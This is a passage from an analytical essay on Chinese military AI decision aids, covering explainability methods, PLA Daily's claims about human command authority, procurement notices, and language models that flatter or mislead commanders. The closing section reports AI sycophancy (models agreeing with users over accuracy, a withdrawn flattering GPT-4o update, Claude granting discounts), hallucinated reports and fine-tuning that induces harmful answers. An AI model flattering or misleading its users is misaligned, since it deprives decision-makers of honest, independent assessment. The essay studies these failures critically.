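A commander also has to read the explanation in time. If she needs 15 seconds for each of the 12 tracks in the air-raid example, she will use three of her four minutes, and 40 targets would take her ten minutes. She may also not understand the numbers. *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026), on protecting connected vehicles from cyberattack, applied all three techniques to one model over 80 test cases. Its estimated Shapley values include +19,248 and −252,899, in units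 of the network's raw scores. The large negative value represents an influence that sensibly kept the system from escalating too early against a deceptive attacker, but an officer on duty would need somebody to explain that to her.

Only tests with users can show whether such displays help. The abstracts of the Nanjing and Xi'an papers describe algorithm comparisons and simulated ablation tests, but mention no trial with officers or pilots. There may be no agreed way to score such a trial, since Lü, Ran and colleagues (2024) noted in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation* that researchers have no common method for measuring how well people and machines work together in teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A later section covers experiments elsewhere that measured how explanations change people's decisions.

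Advice can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful, stable and quick. The explanation shows the commander what to check, but that is not much use unless she has a patrol aircraft nearby to check it.

For these reasons the methods probably help engineers more than commanders. An engineer has days to run heat maps on 10,000 recorded raids, and may find that the network predicts attacks at dawn because exercises always started then. The engineer can correct that before the aid reaches a headquarters, even if a tenth of the heat maps are misleading. A commander who sees one heat map during a raid cannot tell whether it is misleading.

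### Designs that people can read from the start

Chinese engineers also build decision aids whose reasoning is visible without a separate explanation. In the missile-defence design by Xie and colleagues, a deep Q-network assigns the interceptors, but the threat ranking comes from a weighted list of factors. They set the weights with the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare factors two at a time, then adjust the weights according to how much each factor varies among the targets. An officer who disagrees with the ranking can find the weight responsible. In Liu and colleagues' design, the ranking is learned, so an officer could not see the rule that produced it, only the resulting order.

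Aids that match a situation to stored rules or a knowledge graph are even easier to check. Wang Zhaochen and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing among plans in *Research Status and Development of Intelligent Optimization Methods for Mission Schemes*. They found that matching methods respond quickly and can fit a plan closely to requirements, but depend too heavily on their stored library and adapt poorly to complex environments. Learning methods, they found, cope better with changing conditions but need a great deal of training and computing power. The paper also listed credibility among the shortcomings of existing methods, along with dependence on data and limited adaptability.

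*Action-masked reinforcement learning with decision-tree distillation for ship air defense* raises the same problem as the Nanjing paper, that networks trained by reinforcement learning are hard to interpret, and proposes a method meant to balance workable actions with credible ones. Action masking blocks choices the ship cannot carry out, such as firing an empty launcher. In distillation, engineers run the trained network on many situations, record its choices and fit a simpler model to them. Here the simpler model is a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a missile is less than 20 kilometres away and whether a launcher is free.

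A decision tree four questions deep has at most 16 endings, and an officer could learn it by heart. With 12 questions, it can have 4,096, and she could follow a single path but not grasp the whole. If the tree makes the decisions, its explanations are exact, but the ship loses anything the network did better. If the network makes the decisions and the tree only describes them, agreeing in 95 situations out of 100, the explanation will be wrong in the other five, which are likely to be the unusual situations in which the commander most needs it.

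Some authors treat a clear division of work as a form of explainability. *Heterogeneous Task Cooperative Scheduling Architecture for Networked Radar* describes a system for early-warning radars facing a mass drone attack. A central part allocates targets to radars, and each radar schedules its own searching, confirming and tracking. Based on simulation, the paper claims several improvements, including explainability. Simulation can show that such a system tracks more targets, but showing that people understand it better would require testing it with people.

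### Published work from CETC and the PLA

Comparable open work by CETC or PLA institutes on explaining a command-planning aid is hard to find. Such work may be classified, appear under other headings, or be rare. The nearest example from CETC is the review by Lü and colleagues on crewed aircraft working with drones. Two of its four authors worked at CETC's electronics academy in Beijing. The review calls for more attention to explainability because combat demands high reliability.

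The method Lü and colleagues offer for this purpose shows how broadly the Chinese word for explainability can be used. They consider a model that reproduces data *b* as the product of a table of numbers *A* and a list *x* whose entries should mostly be zero. Training normally adjusts *A* and *x* as if they were independent. But the correction to each column of *A* is proportional to the matching entry of *x*, so training stops changing the column when that entry is zero. Their method accounts for this link. They say this clarifies cause and effect in the training process and so improves explainability. They tested the method on training and compressing image-recognition networks.

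That may well produce better models, and it shows an engineer why training stalled, but it would not show a commander why the aid recommends Plan A over Plan B. She would need to know which assumptions the recommendation depends on, such as the chance of a second raid, and how far they would have to change before Plan B came out ahead. Heat maps and Shapley values explain one output at a time, and the Nanjing and Xi'an papers apply them to the next shot or the next manoeuvre. To compare whole plans, an aid would have to vary those assumptions and run both plans again.

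## Who decides: the PLA Daily on commanders and machines

While explanations are this limited, the main safeguard against a bad recommendation is a commander who can reject it. PLA Daily took that position in an article on 31 December 2024. The Star covered the article in English in *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report.

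### "Humans plan and AI executes"

The PLA Daily preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star. Commanders would develop the strategy and tactics, and AI would carry them out under some human oversight. The newspaper also favoured having machines analyse data and suggest actions while commanders make the final decisions.

The aid in the air-raid example drafts plans for the commander to choose from. If humans planned and AI executed instead, her staff would write Plan A themselves, and the software would choose which launcher fires at which of the 12 tracks, and when. The software would have less influence before her decision and more after it. She would approve the plan once, and the software might then make a dozen choices that nobody could reverse once the missiles had launched. PLA Daily noted that even autonomous missile defences typically rely on human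 operators for final decisions. But the slogan alone doesn't show how much a PLA commander would delegate.

PLA Daily gave three reasons for keeping a human in charge, and they differ in strength.

Human decisions are supposed to protect against errors that come from AI's "black-box nature", but they can do so only if the commander has information the aid lacks. Suppose an aid picks the better of two plans in 80 cases out of 100. A commander who can't tell good advice from bad, and overrules it at random in 20 cases, will on average reverse 16 correct choices and four wrong ones, so she will be right in only 68. Now suppose reports from a patrol boat help her catch 15 of the aid's 20 errors, though she also wrongly overrules five good recommendations. She will be right in 90. Opacity would also be a weaker reason for human decisions if engineers found a dependable way to explain a model's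 advice.

PLA Daily argued that AI works within set algorithmic boundaries and often lacks originality, while human commanders respond to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. This is the weakest of its reasons, because AlphaGo surprised professional Go players with some of its moves in 2016. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a program of this kind chooses only among the actions its designers gave it. For example, an aid that can only assign missiles to tracks will never suggest flying the aircraft out of the airfield before the bombers arrive. But the newspaper compares the machine only with a resourceful commander, and a tired officer following a rehearsed drill also lacks originality.

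PLA Daily argued that AI cannot reflect on its actions or answer for them, whereas commanders can refine their plans as circumstances change. Software can also revise a plan when new reports arrive, so adaptability is a poor way to tell the two apart. The moral argument, that AI cannot answer for its actions, is stronger because it doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. Jaehwan Lim's August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks quotes a 2025 PLA Daily article as saying that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

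Still, the argument shows that a person must answer for the decision, not that she must make every choice herself. A ship's captain answers for a collision even if the autopilot was steering. It also seems unfair to blame a commander for accepting advice if she had neither the time nor the information to refuse it. An army could formally satisfy the principle by having an officer approve each recommendation without assessing it.

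### Counting the claim: 2018 to 2025

The December 2024 article was one of many. Lim searched the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 dealt with AI, command or Party control, and among these he counted the articles that explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. He looked for phrases such as "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop".

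| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Explicitly assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Asserting articles as a share of AI articles | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The claim appeared in the PLA Daily about once every eight days in 2018 and about three times a week in 2025. Most of that increase came from the paper publishing more articles about AI. The share of AI articles containing the claim rose by only 1.4 percentage points. If every AI article had the same chance of containing the claim in both years, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

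The comparison also depends on which articles go into the denominator. Many articles about AI describe a drone drill or a warehouse and have no reason to discuss command. Lim reports that articles linking AI to command "roughly tripled" over the same period, so a 3.4-fold rise in the claim means that how often writers on the subject make it has changed little, if at all. The counts are good evidence that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message, but weaker evidence that the newspaper has become more insistent about it.

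A keyword search could count an article about American rules on keeping a human in the loop as a statement about PLA commanders, and it would miss an article that makes the claim in unusual words. The vocabulary may also have become more uniform, making relevant articles easier to find in later years. If the search caught 60 percent of them in 2018 and 80 percent in 2025, the true numbers would be 75 and 191, and the share would have fallen from 7.8 to 7.6 percent. Reading a random sample of articles from each year would show whether this happened.

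Lim treats the totals as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways, and says they can't show what individual officers believe. Since nothing appears in PLA Daily without authorization, he reads the repetition as a sign of institutional commitment rather than of sincerity. This interpretation is more convincing for a claim printed 153 times in a year than for any one column, because the newspaper also prints opposing views.

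Some of the phrases Lim counted allow a good deal of automation. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before the machine takes it. A human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and one "out of the loop" does neither. Lim writes that PLA Daily uses all three terms and describes commanders who delegate limited autonomy while keeping the authority to step in. In the air-raid example, a commander who had to approve each of the 12 engagements within four minutes would have 20 seconds for each. If the software fired unless she objected, she would keep final authority, but it could fire without her review while she spent half a minute on the telephone to the port.

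### Units that leave new equipment in storage

PLA Daily has also complained about commanders who ignore their equipment altogether. Its article of 18 May 2026, as reported by the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, warned that people and equipment still work together poorly in some units. One sign was a lack of trust in the systems. Some units had not properly studied how their new equipment works, and others stored it carefully as "treasures" instead of using it. PLA Daily did not name the units or indicate how common the problem was.

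Soldiers may leave a drone unused because they doubt that it works, because nobody has taught them to fly it, or because they expect to be in trouble if it crashes. Only the first reason could be algorithm aversion, and only if the drone does the job at least as well as the soldiers would. The reasons call for different remedies. Explaining how the drone plans its route might reassure soldiers who distrust it, but it would not help those who fear being blamed for a crash.

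The complaint was about new weapons and equipment in general, including unmanned and intelligent systems, so it is only indirect evidence about decision aids. An inspector might find a neglected decision aid harder to notice than a drone still in its crate, because staff can run the planning software, print its recommendation and then carry out the plan they had already chosen. Detecting this would require a record of what the aid recommended, what the commander ordered and why.

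As a remedy, PLA Daily urged commanders to improve their scientific knowledge and information-technology skills, operate the equipment boldly, and train in complex conditions and high-intensity combat. Commanders' lack of AI knowledge was also a main worry in RAND's survey.

Using the aid boldly corrects neglect but may encourage over-reliance. A unit that goes from following its aid in 30 percent of decisions to following it in 90 percent has improved only if the aid's advice was sound in most of the additional cases. Counting how often units use the aid can't show that. Exercises in which the controllers secretly feed the aid false tracks would show whether officers reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. Tiền Phong mentions no such exercises in its account of the proposals.

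### Officers who may trust the machine too much

PLA Daily is less direct about excessive trust. In 2026 it ran a commentary on command skills and what the author called the challenge of algorithms. Its summary calls for reaffirming and strengthening the irreplaceable role of human wisdom in wartime decisions. It says that algorithms are good at fast calculation, pattern recognition and handling masses of information, while people understand complex situations, grasp the nature of war, make value judgments and bear the ultimate responsibility. The call to strengthen the human role suggests that the author thinks human judgment could weaken, although the summary describes no officer who deferred to a machine and was wrong.

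Other sources give more explicit warnings. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, the PLA affiliates who wrote about escalation in 2022, named automation bias as a danger. A June 2026 article on language models that flatter their users raises a related problem, which the next section covers. In a civilian journal, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who include psychologists at Tsinghua, described trust in machine decisions as a balance between too much and too little. They treated the division of decision-making power as a separate problem, in which the machine may have too much power or too little.

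It makes sense to separate trusting an aid too much from being afraid to overrule it. An officer can distrust an aid and still follow it because regulations, or a superior watching the same screen, make refusal risky. After a defeat, an inquiry may judge a commander more harshly for overruling a correct recommendation than for accepting a wrong one. Such an officer may appear to trust the machine too much. Teaching him about neural networks won't change what he does, but protecting officers who can reasonably explain why they refused might change it.

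### The "five incapables"

PLA Daily's case for human authority assumes that commanders are capable. Yet for about a decade, Chinese military writing has used a stock phrase, the "five incapables" (五个不会), for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, decide on a course of action, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. The phrase is a form of self-criticism meant to encourage better training. It doesn't measure how many officers have these faults, and its regular use doesn't show that the PLA's officers are worse than those of other armies that have not fought a major war for decades.

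Three of the five items on the list are tasks that a decision aid performs, which suggests why the PLA wants one. The aid in the air-raid example labels tracks (judging the situation), ranks plans (deciding) and assigns missiles (deploying forces). It helps much less with understanding higher headquarters' intent and handling the unexpected. The weights in its formula, 0.7 for runways and 0.3 for missiles, represent headquarters' priorities, so an officer who misunderstands them will enter the wrong weights and get a precise answer to the wrong problem. A brittle model is most likely to fail in unexpected situations. An officer who handles surprises badly and an aid trained without them will therefore tend to fail at the same time, which limits how well either can catch the other's mistakes.

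Researchers from the PLA and the National University of Defense Technology built a "digital chief of staff" for battalion commanders that combines large language models with live battlefield data. The Ukrainian magazine Focus reported in 2026 that, in a simulated landing, the system made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced officers and recalled important data with more than 90 percent accuracy under jamming. It also flagged that nobody had located the enemy's reserves and recommended sending reconnaissance units to find them. This advice is useful because it identifies a gap in the commander's knowledge, and she can act on it without seeing how the model works.

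The Russian site VPK.name put the number of officers at five, each with 12 years of service, and reported that the system let commanders act 43 percent faster than before. The reports do not distinguish between helping a commander decide faster and reaching a decision before the commander does. Neither account shows that the faster decisions were better, and five people in one scenario are too few to show how officers in general would perform. VPK.name also wrote that the PLA was already introducing the system at battalion level, but gave no evidence.

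According to Focus, the researchers acknowledged two limits. They had trained the system for coastal operations and had not tested it in cities or mountains. The system also lacks a baseline for commanders who are new or have no record of past decisions. It may therefore be least useful to inexperienced officers, who are the most likely to have the faults on the list.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

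Procurement notices are a better guide than newspaper columns to what the PLA intends to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from companies that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Several were for decision aids, including software to predict the course of "certain types of events" from their time, place and circumstances, and a tool to help operational-level commanders plan responses to major international and domestic events. Others were for automatic matching of intelligence reports by target location, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

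None of the decision-aid requests that Probasco and colleagues quote or describe explicitly requires explanations of the output, tests of its reliability or a step at which a human approves it, although PLA buyers who shared the concerns raised in PLA Daily might ask for these. The closest is a request for software that supports reinforcement learning and accepts "online feedback" from a human or an agent, which would let a person correct the system but would not make it wait for approval. Some requests for network maintenance do seek displays that help human operators notice anomalies and make better-informed decisions.

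This omission is only suggestive, because Probasco and colleagues quote a selection of the notices and did not count how many mention explanations, testing or approval. A short public notice may also leave such requirements to a technical annex or to a military standard that applies to every contract. Probasco and colleagues used a language model to help identify and translate the documents, then checked a large subset by hand. They do not cite the notices individually, and the notices are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily look for the missing clauses.

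PLA buyers write exact requirements when they have something to measure. Some notices for surveillance cameras specified fewer than one erroneous capture in ten million and up to 97 percent accuracy in identifying a face turned 60 degrees to the side. A request for software to detect fabricated videos included three benchmark datasets. The quoted requests for planning software contain nothing comparable, perhaps because there is no agreed way to score a recommended plan.

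Many of the notices allowed only three to six months for the work. Engineers need about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 percent (see the section on testing). A company with a three-month contract would have to run more than three trials a day from the first day, before it had written the software. Probasco and colleagues interpret many of the notices as requests for prototypes, which fits the small budgets and short deadlines. The PLA may add stricter tests before it issues a product to units. The notices do not show whether any product worked or entered service.

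Probasco and colleagues also suggest that the PLA may be particularly interested in decision aids because it does not trust its officers' decision-making skills. If so, this motive is hard to reconcile with PLA Daily's message, because the PLA is relying on weak commanders to catch the mistakes of machines bought to make up for their weakness. A well-designed aid could ease this problem by handling routine calculations, which would give officers more time to question the result. An aid that only presents a ranked list and a countdown would make the problem worse.

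### Calls for more automation

Chinese military writers have also called for more automation than the slogan implies. In August 2026 the Ukrainian site InternetUA described two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA Army Engineering University, wrote that algorithms should produce the best plans and that AI should automate decision-making in real time. Researchers from his university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed strengthening joint human-machine decision-making, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans.

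Zhu's plan reverses "humans plan and AI executes" by having algorithms do the planning. How far he departs from the principle of human authority depends on which decisions he wants to automate. Letting algorithms choose whether to attack an airfield would trouble far more people than letting them choose a radio frequency or a radar's next search sector in real time. His words reached InternetUA in translation, so the exact scope of "decision-making" is uncertain. The other article stays closer to PLA Daily's usual line, and some of its authors are from the same university, which suggests that the subject is still open to discussion there.

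China's top leadership wants the military to adopt AI faster. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading decision-making body, according to InternetUA. That month the PLA Daily published a commentary calling for a leap in intelligent command and control, and a feature on engineers working late at night to upgrade a unit's "digital staff officer" (数智参谋), a name that describes the software as an adviser.

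In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, calls intelligentization the focus of China's recent military reforms. The question in his title is fair, and PLA Daily's frequent praise of human judgment doesn't answer it, because an officer can greatly overestimate what AI will do in a war and still want a general to give the orders.

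### Why PLA Daily insists on human authority

The message may be aimed partly at foreigners. Beijing has submitted papers on the military use of AI to the United Nations and stresses human control. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Peru that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as The Star noted. The agreement covers the order to use the weapons, but not the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, and it doesn't cover conventional war. The defence ministry's March 2026 statement on human primacy, a reply to a question about American use of AI, also addressed a foreign audience.

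This explanation works better for diplomatic statements than for the PLA Daily. The newspaper makes the claim in Chinese about three times a week, far more often than foreign readers would need. It also prints embarrassing material, such as the complaint about units that keep their new equipment in storage. Comparing the military's English-language news with its Chinese articles could test the explanation. If the claim is mainly for foreigners, it should appear in a larger share of the English coverage.

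Officers also have an interest in remaining indispensable. A 2026 PLA Daily commentary on intelligentization opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight almost by force, and often against their commanders' will. Its author evidently expected some resistance. But officers' interests differ. A commander whose judgment the software might replace has reason to stress experience, while the head of a technical university has reason to stress algorithms. Self-interest may explain why individual officers write such articles, but not why the Central Military Commission's newspaper keeps publishing them.

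**Party control** is a better reason, because the Party controls the PLA through people it can appoint, watch and punish. If software made the decisions, discipline inspectors would have nobody to investigate after a disaster, except perhaps its engineers. This fits the newspaper's emphasis on responsibility. But Lim finds that PLA Daily justifies human authority in professional rather than political terms, and the RAND team found no article about making military AI politically reliable. Distrust of officers can also be a reason for more automation, because a central command system could show headquarters where a subordinate departed from the recommended plan. So Party control better explains why somebody must answer for a decision than how much that person should leave to the machine.

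Lim connects the message with the purges. He traces both the purges and the turn to AI to Xi's distrust of his army's competence. He argues that the newspaper insists experienced commanders are irreplaceable while the PLA is running out of them. By January 2026, five of the six men Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. The only member left besides Xi had made his career in discipline inspection and had never led troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that permanent appointees hold barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts and interim appointees hold nearly half.

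The contradiction applies at the top of the PLA but is less clear lower down. Most decision aids in the Chinese literature would serve a battalion, a ship or an air-defence headquarters, and the removal of senior generals does not show that those posts lack capable officers. The shortage may also be temporary. Joel Wuthnow, another analyst Lim discusses, expects the disruption to pass and worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders may have less standing to contradict Xi. If he is right, the PLA could have officers who can tell that a recommendation is wrong but are unwilling to say so once their superiors have endorsed it.

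The published counts cannot show that the purges caused PLA Daily's insistence on human authority. Both 2018 and 2025 came before Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were removed, and the newspaper was already asserting human authority in 2018. Monthly counts would be more useful, because a jump soon after each major purge would support a connection, while a steady rise alongside coverage of AI would suggest that writers were repeating a standard formula.

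Prudence probably explains much of the message. Chinese engineers have described opaque models, brittle performance and scarce data in detail, and an officer who has read their work has good reason to want a person in charge. Prudence and Party control also support each other, since both require a named commander who can refuse the machine's advice and answer for the result. But a prudent military would also write requirements for testing and explanations into its contracts, have officers practise rejecting bad advice in exercises, and protect those who overrule an aid for good reasons. Any of these steps would be stronger evidence of human control than articles in PLA Daily.

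## Language models that flatter or mislead a commander

A commander can keep the final decision and still lose the benefit of a second opinion if her software mostly agrees with her. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer questions, summarise reports and draft plans. PLA Daily warned on 9 June 2026 that sycophancy is far more dangerous in military work than in daily life. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) covered the article in the South China Morning Post the next day.

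### From user feedback to misjudgment

PLA Daily traced the fault to training methods and human feedback. In Liu's account, a model that adapts to its users strengthens their prejudices, confirms choices they have already made and leaves out alternatives. Tactical and strategic misjudgments, losses and collateral damage become more likely as armies bring such models into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, an Italian report based on Indian coverage, adds that officers check the model's output less and so miss more of its errors.

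In the air-raid example, suppose the commander thinks the bombers are heading for the port, although the tracks point to the airfield. She asks a language model for evidence of a raid on the port, and it picks out the three reports that fit. She asks for a plan, and it drafts a defence of the port. Then she has it play the enemy in a wargame, and the simulated bombers fly to the port. The intelligence, the plan and the wargame agree, but all three started from her guess. If she began 70 percent sure and treated each result as an independent check that is right 80 percent of the time, she would end up 99 percent sure.

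According to AGC Communication News, PLA Daily called this hidden deception a cognitive weapon of "soft death" that can wear away a commander's independent judgment. The word "weapon" is misleading because the fault can occur without an enemy, though an enemy could exploit it by sending false reports that match the commander's expectations.

Neither account mentions a PLA unit being misled by sycophancy, or a test of a PLA model. Civilian newspapers were also covering the subject. The Workers' Daily column *当心被AI的"甜言蜜语"牵着走* (2026), on AI's "sweet talk", responded to a story that another Chinese newspaper ran on 9 June, the same day as the PLA Daily article. PLA Daily may therefore have applied a current civilian worry to war without any complaints from units.

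### Why training on approval can reward agreement

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. Reviewers see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers usually calculate the probability that a reviewer prefers one answer to the other by putting the difference between the two scores into the formula used for the radar score in the section on enemy deception.

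If reviewers comparing two equally accurate answers choose the one that agrees with the user 60 percent of the time, the reward model will score that answer about 0.41 higher. If reviewers can easily check the facts and choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90 percent of the time, correctness adds 2.2 to the score and easily outweighs agreement. But on a hard question they might choose the correct answer only 55 percent of the time, so correctness adds 0.20. A wrong answer that agrees with the user will then score higher than a correct one that doesn't. Many military questions are hard in this way, since few reviewers can check a judgment about an enemy commander's intentions.

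In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the update made the model flatter users. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Workers' Daily, developers want a popular product, and pleasing the user is the most direct way to get one. An army has no such commercial motive, but a commercial model it adopts may still flatter its users.

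*AI Sycophancy* (Li, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop for the company's staff. Claude gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and the shop lost money.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable model became more convinced that they were in the right. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The study didn't examine military decisions, but it suggests that an army can't detect sycophancy by asking officers whether they like the software.

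### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a commander is right in 70 percent of a certain kind of judgment. Bayes' rule gives the odds that she is right once an aid has agreed with her:

new odds = old odds × (chance the aid agrees if she is right) / (chance it agrees if she is wrong)

A flattering aid might agree 95 percent of the time when she is right and 80 percent when she is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. An aid that ignores her opinion and is right 80 percent of the time agrees in 80 percent of cases when she is right and 20 percent when she is wrong, so its agreement multiplies the odds by four. Over 1,000 yes-or-no judgments, the two aids would produce these results:

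| | Flattering aid | Independent aid |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her | 905 | 620 |
| She is wrong, and the aid agrees | 240 | 60 |
| Disagrees with her | 95 | 380 |
| She is wrong, and the aid disagrees | 60 | 240 |
| Chance she is right after it agrees | 73% | 90% |
| Chance she is right after it disagrees | 37% | 37% |

With these figures, an objection from either aid should reduce her confidence in a judgment to 37 percent. But the flattering aid objects far less often, and catches 60 of her 300 errors while the independent one catches 240. If she mistakes the flattering aid for an independent one, she will expect about 90 errors among the 905 judgments it supports, instead of the actual 240.

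The flattering aid's accuracy also depends on who uses it. It is right 72.5 percent of the time for this commander, but 87.5 percent of the time for a colleague whose own judgment is right nine times out of ten. A developer who tests it only with excellent officers will therefore overestimate its accuracy for weaker ones, who need the help more.

### Hallucination and the information cocoon

A language model can also mislead a commander who has expressed no opinion, by producing fluent output that is false or has no basis in its sources, which is usually called hallucination. For example, it might cite a message from a coastal radar station that sent nothing that night. A clerk can catch this by looking for the message. Catching sycophancy requires comparing the model's conclusions when the commander states different opinions, because a model that changes its conclusion to match hers may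 still cite only real messages.

PLA Daily used the term "information cocoon" (信息茧房) for a result of sycophancy. The term comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein and describes what happens when people see mostly information that suits them. Sputnik Arabic, relaying the South China Morning Post, says cocoons form because systems learn from information their users supply, which narrows what the users see later. If a commander asks about a port every morning for a month, the aid may start to put port reports first and leave out those about the airfield. Every item in its summary could be true, so somebody would have to check what the aid omitted to find the problem.

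The National University of Defense Technology's "digital chief of staff", described in the previous section, uses language models, so it could have all three faults. According to VPK.name, it filters out noise and reveals hidden threats. If the filter learned from a commander's past questions, it could create an information cocoon. The system's reported accuracy of more than 90 percent in recalling important data doesn't distinguish omissions from inventions. Out of 50 important items, it might leave out four or invent four, and fixing a tendency to miss real minefields would take different measures from fixing a tendency to invent them.

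### From distrust to too much trust

Most of the complaints in Bresnick's survey of articles from 2020 to 2022 were about models that officers could not understand or rely on. Some of that worry remained in August 2025, when researchers from an unnamed department of the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff published a paper describing a "trust crisis" over opaque AI decisions, according to Colville, in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*. They also complained of inertia in a traditional military system that resists AI. Ten months later, PLA Daily warned of the opposite problem, too much trust in AI.

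Language models make excessive trust more likely because they answer in ordinary sentences and can give a reason for almost anything. An officer who receives only a score of 0.69 for Plan A knows that she has not seen an argument for it. If a model writes three sensible paragraphs in favour of Plan A, she may think she has seen one, even though the model could have written three equally sensible paragraphs for Plan B. Users can also easily reveal their opinions in conversation, and the model may then flatter them by agreeing. An older aid that labels radar tracks can make mistakes, but it has no input for what the commander hopes is true, so it cannot adjust its answer to please her.

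How far the PLA depends on language models is uncertain, and some reports have exaggerated it. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which makes one of those models, fell 11.5 percent on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined the underlying paper, published in the journal *Command Control & Simulation* in December 2023. It called the paper vague and confusing, and found no military AI in it and no experiment on the commercial models.

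The evidence has improved since then, especially for intelligence work. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA has designed intelligence systems based on generative AI and has probably bought some. Haver thinks it very likely that the PLA and the defence industry have used proprietary and open-source models to develop such tools, including some from foreign companies. The stated aims are faster, cheaper and more accurate work on a larger scale.

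DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a model that anyone could download. An army can run such a model on its own computers without a contract with the developer, so military use is easy and hard to trace. Yoon (2026) wrote in a Korean newspaper article, *중국, 자국군 '지능화'하면서 美 AI 경고…사드 이전에 '반색'*, that China was working to integrate DeepSeek and other domestic AI into command and control, weapons and intelligence analysis, but gave no source. Reuters had firmer evidence in October 2025, reporting that about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. But these tenders, like the older notices that Probasco and colleagues studied, don't show what a headquarters uses.

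The best evidence suggests that the PLA has been testing language models for command. Chieh Chung, a Taiwanese defence analyst quoted in United Daily News' *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢*, said that the PLA tested a command tool with a language model at battalion level in early 2026. He said the PLA's work on AI for understanding the battlefield was moving from theory to trials in front-line units. His account is more cautious than VPK.name's claim that battalions were already receiving the digital chief of staff. If Chieh is right, the PLA Daily article appeared while the PLA could still change how it uses such tools.

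Retraining a model for military work can introduce new faults. Colville describes a study in *Nature* in which training on a small set of harmful examples made GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 more likely to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A PLA supplier that adapts an open model with a few thousand staff documents should therefore also test it on subjects those documents don't cover. Colville notes that Chinese state media covered the study but gave the impression that it had tested only Western models. An officer who relied on that coverage might wrongly conclude that Chinese models don't have this problem.

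### The remedies PLA Daily proposed

PLA Daily recommended changes to algorithms, institutional safeguards and training for personnel. AGC Communication News said a model's advice on command or intelligence should always come with its main assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion, alternative scenarios, a risk assessment, and evidence that staff can verify.

These requirements help only if the answers are specific. A model that must list three objections to every plan will list three even when the plan is good, and officers will soon stop reading objections like "the enemy may act unexpectedly". An objection such as "Plan A fails if a second raid arrives within 40 minutes, because the launchers need 50 to reload" is useful because a logistics officer can check the reload time. A commander also learns nothing from a risk level if the model calls every plan "medium risk", and she can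 find out what the label means only by comparing past labels with what happened.

The newspaper also wanted developers to give models "anti-flattery" training and test how well they keep to the facts under pressure. A good test would be to ask each question three times, once without an opinion from the user, once with a correct opinion and once with a wrong one. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without an opinion but only 45 when the user suggests the wrong answer, the drop of 35 measures the effect of the suggestion. Testers should also check for overcorrection. A model that objects to 60 percent of a commander's judgments, whether they are correct or wrong, sounds independent, but its objections don't help her tell which judgments are wrong.

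A simpler remedy is missing from these accounts of the article. The commander could ask for the model's assessment before she reveals her own, or have a staff officer put the question in neutral words. This would remove much of the opportunity for flattery, though not the errors that the model would make anyway. It requires discipline, because a system that stores earlier conversations may already have a record of which answer she prefers.

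Human review is the weakest of the remedies, because PLA Daily itself expected excessive trust in the model to reduce checking. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) makes a related criticism of the idea that a person's presence is a safeguard. Cognitive offloading means leaving mental work to a tool. A reviewer's approval adds little protection if he has stopped working through such problems himself.

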